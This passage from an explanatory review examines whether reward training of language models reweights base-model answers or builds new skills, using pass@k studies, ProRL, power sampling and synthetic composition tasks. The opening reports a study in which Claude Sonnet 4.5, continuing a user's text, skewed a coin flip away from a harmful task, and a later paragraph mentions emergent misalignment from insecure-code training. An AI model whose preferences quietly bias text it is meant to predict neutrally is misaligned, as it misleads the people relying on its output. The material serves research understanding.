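*The persona selection model* reports a change even further from the usual training data. Post-training teaches Claude to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but in this test Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side. In the user's message, a coin flip decides the assistant's task. The task is to calculate the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip.

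Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers built 50 versions by pairing five tasks that the model tends to prefer with five that it tends to avoid. Each pairing appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped, so a general bias towards "heads" can't explain the result. Across these versions, Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome leading to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

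*The persona selection model* offers three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. The assistant's traits may instead have spread to everything the network writes, including other characters' words. In the paper's example, the unwanted task is also dangerous, so a general tendency to avoid text that leads to harmful content would produce the same result. Sonnet 4.5 shows such a tendency outside conversations. When given the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject.

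Training affects unrewarded answers unevenly. Without conversation formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. The coin-flip test also can't isolate the effect of reward, because it compares the base model with the fully post-trained model, whose training may include supervised examples.

### Is spillover still reuse?

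Defenders of the reweighting view can reply that shared weights only spread the effects of reward along features that pretraining built. On this view, B rose with A because the base model already represented them similarly. They can give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to broadly harmful behavior.

In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, the existing token vectors determine which tokens gain probability at each moment in training. Wei and colleagues looked at the positions where reward training had changed the next-token probabilities most. In 89% to 99% of cases, the trained model's top choice was already among the base model's top three. After training on instructions, the first token of responses to competition problems was an exception. The new top choice there had a median rank of 14.5 in one base model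 and 18 in the other, with average base probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4%.

But the claim that training reuses features is weaker than the claim that it tilts the base model by the reward. Any trained model that gives every answer a probability above zero is a tilt of its base model for some reward, β · log(π/π₀). Calling the result a tilt therefore rules something out only if the reward in the formula is the one the developers used. In the example with three answers, a developer who knew every base probability and every reward would predict 0.4% for B, but the actual result is 10%. Predicting that result also requires knowing how the network's weights connect A and B.

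Spillover also weakens the argument that training can't reinforce answers it never samples. Suppose raising an answer's probability on one prompt from 1% to 99% increases a shared score by 9.2, and the right answer to a harder prompt depends on the same score. If that answer started with a one-in-a-million probability, it would now have a probability of about 1%, even though training had never sampled it. GRPO would then sample it often enough to reinforce it.

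The reply also assumes that the features stay fixed. The base model's weights determine the gradient overlaps at the first update, but every update changes the weights and therefore the later overlaps. After a long run, rewarding one answer may change others through overlaps that training has altered. *The persona selection model* expresses sympathy for the idea of post-training as elicitation, but describes the view that fine-tuning simply conditions the base model as somewhat too strong for the evidence.

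## What does repeated sampling from the base model show?

If reward training only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should solve every question the trained model solves, given enough tries. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k measures coverage, or how many questions a model can solve at all if someone picks out the right answer.

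Training can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its coverage, the share of questions it solves at least once in many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of ten questions 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them every time and never solves the other two. Accuracy rises from 5% to 80%, but with 100 tries per question, the base model will probably solve all ten at least once, while the trained model still solves only eight.

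In practice, researchers draw n answers to a question, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@5 is 78%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all questions.

### Base models catch up

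Yue, Chen and colleagues made this test well known in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They drew 128 answers per question on most benchmarks and 1,024 on some. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

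The curves were similar for programming and visual reasoning. The starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training, so the results measure only what the reward stage added.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it as training went on.

| Training steps | Training questions, 1 attempt | Training questions, 256 attempts | New questions from the same source, 256 attempts | MATH500, 256 attempts |
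|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on the training questions more than quadrupled while coverage slowly fell. The paper's summary, that base models consistently surpass trained ones given many attempts, is a little too strong. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models still beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three narrowly beat it on the new questions.

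Trained models vary their answers less, which could explain the lost coverage. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as random as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* found the same pattern in October 2026 with newer models. It applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and drew 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 256 attempts, they were nearly level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the trained model led by 28.3% to 19.8% with one attempt but trailed by 66.8% to 68.3% with 256.

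*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after training but got wrong before it when always choosing the likeliest token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sampled attempt, so they were not especially hard for it. Testing whether training can add anything on problems the base model almost never solves would require harder problems.

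### Questions gained and lost

The best-known claim of such an addition comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu, Diao and colleagues ran reward training for unusually long, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), they showed that this could expand a model's reasoning boundary on tasks where the starting model does poorly, in this case two-dimensional letter puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. On this view, base models catch up only in fields such as mathematics, where pretraining has already prepared them well.

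Wu and colleagues retested ProRL's models with far more attempts. Four of ProRL's eight authors are also authors of *The Invisible Leash?*, so this is not a hostile replication. They place each question in one of four categories, according to which model produces at least one accepted answer:

- preservation: both models do
- expansion: only the trained model does
- shrinkage: only the starting model does
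- out of support: neither does

Most mathematics comparisons used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question, and most others 1,024 or 2,048. OLMo had 256.

| Trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
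| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, though the difference is sometimes small enough that it could be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses would occur about a third of the time. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, which gained 48 questions and lost 175, the chance is less than one in a billion.

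However, the raw counts make discovery look rarer than it was. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the 841 questions that its starting model had failed, and failed 6.8% of the 2,563 that its starting model had solved. Training therefore changed the outcome at similar rates in the two groups, and there was a net loss largely because the starting model had already solved most of the questions.

None of the starting models is a base model. ProRL began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on answers written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The counts therefore measure what the reward stage did to a post-trained model, and we can't tell from them how much of that model's coverage came from pretraining.

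Two Reasoning Gym tasks show what the categories can hide. In graph_color_vertex20, the model has to color 20 points so that no two connected points share a color. In leg_counting, it adds up the legs of the animals in a list.

| Attempts | Coloring, starting model | Coloring, ProRL | Legs, starting model | Legs, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88% | 4% | 28% |
| 16 | 4% | 100% | 16% | 30% |
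| 128 | 25% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 41% | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| 2,048 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 4,096 | 90% | 100% | – | – |

Wu and colleagues present the coloring task as an example of expansion because ProRL was still ahead at the largest budget, but reweighting alone could account for a jump from almost nothing to 88%. The starting model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once. If it solves a typical one about once in 2,000 attempts, an exact tilt at β = 0.1 would solve that puzzle 92% of the time.

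The starting model's curve rises by 4 percentage points from 512 to 1,024 attempts, then by 36 points from 1,024 to 2,048. If the attempts are independent and the settings fixed, later attempts should on average add less than earlier ones. The second increase covers twice as many attempts, so it should be at most about twice the first. Chance or a change in procedure may have distorted the figures for large numbers of attempts.

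On leg counting, ProRL reached 30% at two attempts and did not improve with more, while the starting model overtook it at some point after 128 attempts. On a task about family relationships, ProRL led 84% to 14% at one attempt, but at the largest number of attempts the starting model reached 100% and ProRL 88%.

ProRL's lead also persisted on two other tasks, arc_1d and boxnet. After 16,384 attempts on boxnet, ProRL had solved 49% of questions and the starting model had solved 35%. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made partly reliable steps reliable enough for the model to complete a whole solution, or taught the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts.

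### Answers in the wrong format

The second explanation matters because the checker had been rejecting many of the starting model's correct answers. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and mostly wrote answers in the format the checker accepted. The starting model wrote fractions in mathematical typesetting code, put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or gave a number's prime factors with exponents when the checker required them written out as repeated multiplication.

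Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and wrote conversion rules so that correct answers in the wrong format counted, which means their results are not directly comparable with ProRL's original Reasoning Gym scores. Without these corrections, a model that can solve a puzzle but can't format the answer appears unable to solve it, and reward training then seems to have created the skill. On a task that asks for dice probabilities, the starting model scored 0% with one attempt per question even after the corrections, but it solved every question within 8,192 attempts.

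### Supervised training kept more coverage

Training can raise a model's accuracy without reducing its coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset in two ways, using supervised fine-tuning on supplied solutions and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They compared each trained model with the base model at 256 attempts per question. Supervised training kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Excluding the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the supervised model solved 97 questions that the base model did not, and failed 46 that the base model solved. For the DAPO model, those numbers were 45 and 110.

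DAPO still gave the better first answer on several benchmarks. On Minerva, it scored 40.8% against 36.0% with one attempt, but 55.2% against 66.9% with 256 attempts, where the base model scored 63.2%. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. Supplied solutions can contain steps the model would almost never have sampled, whereas reward training uses only the model's own attempts.

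Repeated measurements during a DAPO run showed that coverage declined gradually. On an olympiad benchmark, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 70% to 73% partway through the run, then fell to 67% by the end.

Final answers also became more concentrated. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers in 32 attempts, which is higher when a model spreads its attempts over more answers. For ProRL, it fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Over the same training, average entropy per token, which reflects how varied the model's word choice is, rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Randomness in the text is therefore a poor guide to how many different answers a model still produces.

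### An exact tilt cannot lose coverage

Wu and colleagues proved that the exact optimum for a right-or-wrong reward never lowers a question's success rate c. It therefore never lowers the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − c)^k, so expected pass@k can't fall at any k.

Reweighting by correctness would not make a correct answer harder to find, but measured coverage falls after training. The trained models therefore appear not to be the exact tilts that the formula gives as the optimum. This weakens any argument from the formula that training only reweights, though the curves still support the informal claim that training finds little the starting model couldn't find.

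There are three possible objections to this inference. The first is that the results are due to chance, which can't explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains because chance produces gains as often as losses.

Decoding settings are harder to rule out as a cause of the deficit. The proof applies to samples from a model's full distribution, but both teams sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a correct solution needs a token just inside that limit in the starting model and just outside it in the trained model, the solution disappears from the trained model's samples even though its probability in the full distribution has barely changed. Some tests varied the temperature and still found a deficit, but none sampled from the full distribution.

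The most serious objection is that the formula makes predictions only for training prompts, while benchmarks consist mostly of other questions, on which shared weights can move probability in any direction. The table of training steps above helps address this objection because it includes the training questions. Coverage on them fell from 67.2% to 64.3%, a net loss of about 58 questions if the figures cover all 2,000. That is only one run, and it had no KL penalty, so the tilting formula doesn't strictly apply. But the best possible model without a penalty would always be right on any question that has a correct answer, so this model still moved away from that optimum on the questions it lost.

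The trained model also gained much less accuracy than the formula allows. An exact tilt at β = 0.1 would correctly answer, on the first try, nearly every question the base model solved within 256 attempts. That would give an accuracy of about 67% on the training questions, but the trained model reached only 42.5%. Unlike the exact tilt, real training leaves the model unreliable on many questions the base model can sometimes solve, and it makes correct answers to some others harder to find.

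### Failures and lucky guesses

A model that fails n times in a row could still have a success rate as high as roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.037% for 8,192 attempts. An exact tilt at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 89%, so reweighting alone could take a question from no successes in 8,192 attempts to being solved most of the time. ProRL's 48 gains are therefore weak evidence that training created anything new. Its losses are also weak evidence that training removed anything, since the trained model may still have a small chance of finding a solution it missed in 8,192 attempts.

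If k is large enough, the test is meaningless, because random typing would eventually produce every short solution. Yue and colleagues reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. This rules out random typing but not lucky guesses, which need far fewer attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would hit the right one within 1,024 guesses 64% of the time, and within 8,192 guesses almost always. Models don't guess evenly, but faulty reasoning still yields many different numbers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model 8.0. Because the base model's guesses are more varied, it probably solves more problems by luck at large k.

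To see how much lucky guessing mattered, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of six questions for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The AIME samples are tiny, but programming results are consistent with them, and lucky guesses are less likely there because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

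Nobody reports a comparable check of the results in *The Invisible Leash?* at 8,192 attempts, where luck matters more. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks check only the final answer and that rare false acceptances can affect the results with so many attempts. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who argue that pass@k should count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. Using that stricter measure, they find stronger signs that RLVR encourages correct reasoning.

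### Sampling the base model more cleverly

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among many. A stronger demonstration of latent ability would get a good first answer from the base model without training or a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this by drawing from the "power distribution", which raises the base probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

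p_α(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α

They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The resulting distribution is a tilt of the base model, because π₀⁴ equals π₀ · exp(3 log π₀). The reward is the answer's log-probability under the base model, with no term for correctness, and β is one third.

The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose 40% of answers begin with A and are identical, while 60% begin with B and split evenly among three continuations. The most likely answer is then the one that begins with A. With α = 4, the power distribution begins with A 84% of the time. Sampling at the matching temperature of ¼ begins with A only 16% of the time, because it favors the more common first word without accounting for how the answers split afterward.

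Computing the exact distribution would require summing over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there on. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely that version is under the base model compared with the old one. After ten of these proposals, it moves on to the next block. On MATH500, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

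The table gives their single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO model had trained on mathematics only.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. It also kept the base model's coverage on MATH500 at large k, where GRPO's levelled off. But lowering the temperature had already recovered two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, so much of the apparent effect of training was that the model chose unlikely tokens less often. Some of power sampling's largest leads were over GRPO runs that had worked poorly. On Phi-3.5-mini, it beat GRPO by 73.2% to 13.4% at programming, but that GRPO run had barely improved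 the model's mathematics and had made its programming worse.

Follow-up work in 2026 reduced the computation the method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many candidate answers in parallel and reports comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, and reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model.

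*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared the original power sampler with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on Qwen3 models, a tougher baseline than the one in the table. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2 to 4 percentage points for three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 20.0% without it, while the trained model scored 26.7%. Across all the AIME problems, the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling.

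A poor approximation of the power distribution might explain this. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) tested that explanation by training a model to match the distribution much more closely. That model beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably suited to the task, so the gains don't seem to come from better approximation.

Power sampling makes the model's likeliest answer even likelier, which helps when that answer is correct but is a reason to expect failure on hard questions. If a wrong answer has a probability of 20% and the right one 1%, raising both to the fourth power changes the odds against the right answer from 20:1 to 160,000:1. Reward training can help even when the likeliest answer is wrong, because the checker supplies information that likelihood does not. The AIME results therefore show that reward training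 does more than sharpen the base model. They don't show that it goes beyond reweighting, because reweighting answers by correctness would also raise the probability of the right answer in this example.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* also built a hybrid of the base and trained models, and its results complicate the use of coverage to measure what training adds. At each token, the hybrid used the trained model's top choice if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model. About 4% of tokens came from the trained model. With Qwen3-4B, the hybrid solved 19.0% of the AIME problems with one attempt, close to the trained model's 19.8%. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5%, about 6 percentage points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

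Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the trained model's accuracy gain. The trained model's later word choices were harder to copy. It often writes "Wait" where it rechecks its work, but rules that inserted "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned something about which word to choose where, but this didn't show in its pass@256, which was no better than the base model's.

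## Can reinforcement learning build a skill the base model lacks?

Outsiders rarely know what a released model's pretraining text contained, so they can't tell whether a skill that appears after reward training was there before. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing tasks that no pretraining text could contain, or by pretraining a small model themselves on text they generated.

### Learning from random weights

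Reinforcement learning can create skill without any pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that before language models, researchers often trained networks from scratch, and the networks learned new skills. They give AlphaZero as probably the most famous example, which started from random weights and went on to beat human experts at Go.

AlphaZero is consistent with the support theorem, because a network with random weights gives every legal move some probability. It also had successes to learn from right away. It played against itself, and one side wins nearly every game of Go, so even clumsy early games contained winning moves to reinforce. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish when asked for a proof, and every attempt would score 0. Pretraining makes the first successes common enough for reward training to find them.

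### Combining known functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the function's output. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 such examples, so that it had to remember what each function did.

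They then trained the model on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing it the functions' definitions. They split the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one and tested on combinations from the other. One version used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise. Another used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate its own correct answers.

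| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reward training on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

Reward training on pairs, or on a mixture of single functions and pairs, also improved results on longer chains. On chains of five functions, the model trained on the mixture outperformed the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On mathematics benchmarks, by contrast, base models usually catch up with reward-trained models as the number of attempts grows.

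The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Reward training on strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic operations, but a model that hadn't learned them failed completely.

A skeptic can reply that Llama already knew how to read nested functions, since code is full of them. The first round of fine-tuning contained only single calls and may have taught the model to ignore nesting. The errors fit this explanation. Before reward training on pairs of functions, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting entirely. Afterwards, none did, and most remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. Testing the original Llama on nested calls, with the definitions in the prompt,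 would show how much of the skill it already had.

But if the model only needed a reminder, rejection fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate its own correct answers, should have helped more. This method is the closest practical equivalent to filtering the base model for correct answers, so its weak result suggests that reward training did more than filter. The comparison is imperfect because rejection fine-tuning used a learning rate 20 times higher, and only reward training learned from failures.

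The tilting formula doesn't explain the result either. Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0. The test used functions that never appeared in the second stage of training, so any improvement on them had to come through shared weights.

### When models fail to combine skills

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result it describes as in tension with this one. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the individual calculations.

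The two results may differ because reward training began with tasks of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved. A model that has never practiced combining calculations will rarely complete a chain of three to five, so reward training in the other study may have had almost no successes to reinforce.

The choice of training problems also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reward training, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because their training included no combined problems. When they trained their own model on single functions, it failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also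 improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But models trained without the pairs already solved many of the three-problem chains, so the improvement could come from using an existing skill more reliably.

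The structure of a solution matters as well as its length, so greater reliability over longer answers doesn't explain everything. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Even among trees of the same depth, those with most of the calculation in the right-hand branch remained difficult.

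### From no successes to almost all

*RL Grokking Recipe* describes a task that a model never solved before training. The task is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

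Ordinary GRPO failed because every attempt scored 0. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and almost no programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. The paper calls this jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalization after a long period with little visible progress.

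A model that fails all 12,800 attempts before training could still have an average success rate as high as 0.02%, and an exact tilt at β = 0.1 would raise that to more than 80%. The puzzles also require finite-state machines, which are programs that move between a few states as they read symbols. Pretraining text contains many of these, so the model may mainly have learned to write a familiar kind of program in an unfamiliar language. But training changed more than the output format, because the prompt already explained the language and the model had still failed with 128 attempts per puzzle.

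Partial credit didn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial-credit score rose a little and leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first also had mixed results. The model almost completely mastered HAS after a sequence of puzzles that ended with pattern matching, but it made no progress on HAS after a sequence that ended with puzzles of similar difficulty in which colors stood for binary digits.

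The same paper trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered features such as rotating containers and gravity separately. Afterwards, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, up from nearly none. The paper suggests that combining skills is easier in code because a program can merge two existing modules. The model still solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as recognizing when a ball's path repeats exactly.

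### Models with a known pretraining history

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on problems of 2 to 10 operations but did not raise coverage, the share of problems solved within a set number of attempts (here 128). When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, coverage rose on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were already familiar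 or far too hard produced no such gains. This could explain why released models gain little coverage on familiar mathematics benchmarks.

However, the longer problems used the same operations as the shorter ones. A model that became more reliable at each step could therefore go from almost always failing to often succeeding, without learning any new kind of step.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular story setting, always in two-operation problems. Reward training then used problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. It failed when the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but worked at 1%. The support theorem can't explain the failure at 0.1%, because the model still gives every answer some probability, but training needed the basic steps to be common enough to build on.

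In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task that a model can't fully solve just by becoming more reliable at what it learned in pretraining. They invented rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, such as "dff" with "b", and pretrained a model from scratch on sequences that applied one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On harder puzzles, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

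To solve these puzzles, the model needed shortcuts that combine steps into one. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Pretraining included no such shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of 16 puzzles at the easiest level and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After reward training that included neither of those two levels, the model could reliably solve puzzles at both within 16 attempts.

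The researchers checked every step against the rules. Early successes mostly applied one rule at a time, but valid shortcuts became more common than single rules after about 12,500 training iterations. By the end, most of the sequential shortcuts had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. This method imitates every step of a successful answer, including the mistakes. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same puzzle, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

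The experiment is still compatible with reweighting. The base model could occasionally skip a step by accident and produce a valid shortcut, which training then reinforced. The shortcuts may have started as rare errors, but a reliable method built from them is new by most practical standards. In other runs, whether shortcuts emerged depended on how well pretraining had organized single rules into longer reductions.

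Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values. After GRPO, the model could find, within 16 attempts, compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. We know less about what Qwen had already learned, though, because the rules for simplifying such circuits are in standard textbooks.

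### Right answers by the wrong method

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when a reward for the final answer also teaches the right steps. In their simplified model, the network already has a fixed set of operations, and training only changes how often it chooses each one at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step as

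ρ = P(correct final answer | the model chooses the operation) / P(correct final answer | it chooses another)

On average, training makes an operation more likely when its ρ is above 1 and less likely when its ρ is below 1. If, at every step, ρ is at least 1 + α for the right operation and below 1 for every wrong one, the number of updates needed grows with (1 + 1/α) times the square of the number of steps. Training also takes more updates if the right operations are rare at the start.

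In the earlier example, the model gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time. If each wrong choice halves the chance of a correct final answer, the right choice always doubles that chance, so α is 1. Training can improve each choice separately, without needing a perfect solution, which the model produces about once in a million attempts.

Other problems don't allow such partial progress. In a parity problem, the model must multiply a hidden selection of numbers from a list, each 1 or −1. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time by chance, so choosing one number correctly helps only if all the other choices are also correct. With 20 numbers and a model that chooses at random, α is about one in 500,000, and training time can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

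Training can also settle on the wrong method. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two numbers. Appending 1 and 1 is always correct, while appending 2 and 2 is correct only if the prompt was 1. Let p be the probability that the model chooses 1 at each step. If it chooses 1 first, it must choose 1 again, so it succeeds with probability p. If it chooses 2 first, it must choose 2 again and the prompt must have been 1, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Choosing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above one third.

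A model that starts at p = 0.2 is initially correct 36% of the time, but with large enough batches, training moves it towards always choosing 2, which is correct only half the time. A model that starts at p = 0.4 is initially correct 34% of the time but reaches 100%. A model's initial accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy after training.

When the prompt is 2, a model with p = 0.2 answers correctly 4% of the time, and the exact optimum, a tilt at β = 0.1, would raise that to 99.9%. Training fails because the model in this example uses the same probabilities for both prompts, so successes on one prompt reinforce the wrong choice on the other.

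Barzilai and colleagues leave out the KL penalty and assume the operations themselves never change. Their theory therefore explains how training can combine existing skills, but not whether it can create new ones.

### Ciphers and chess

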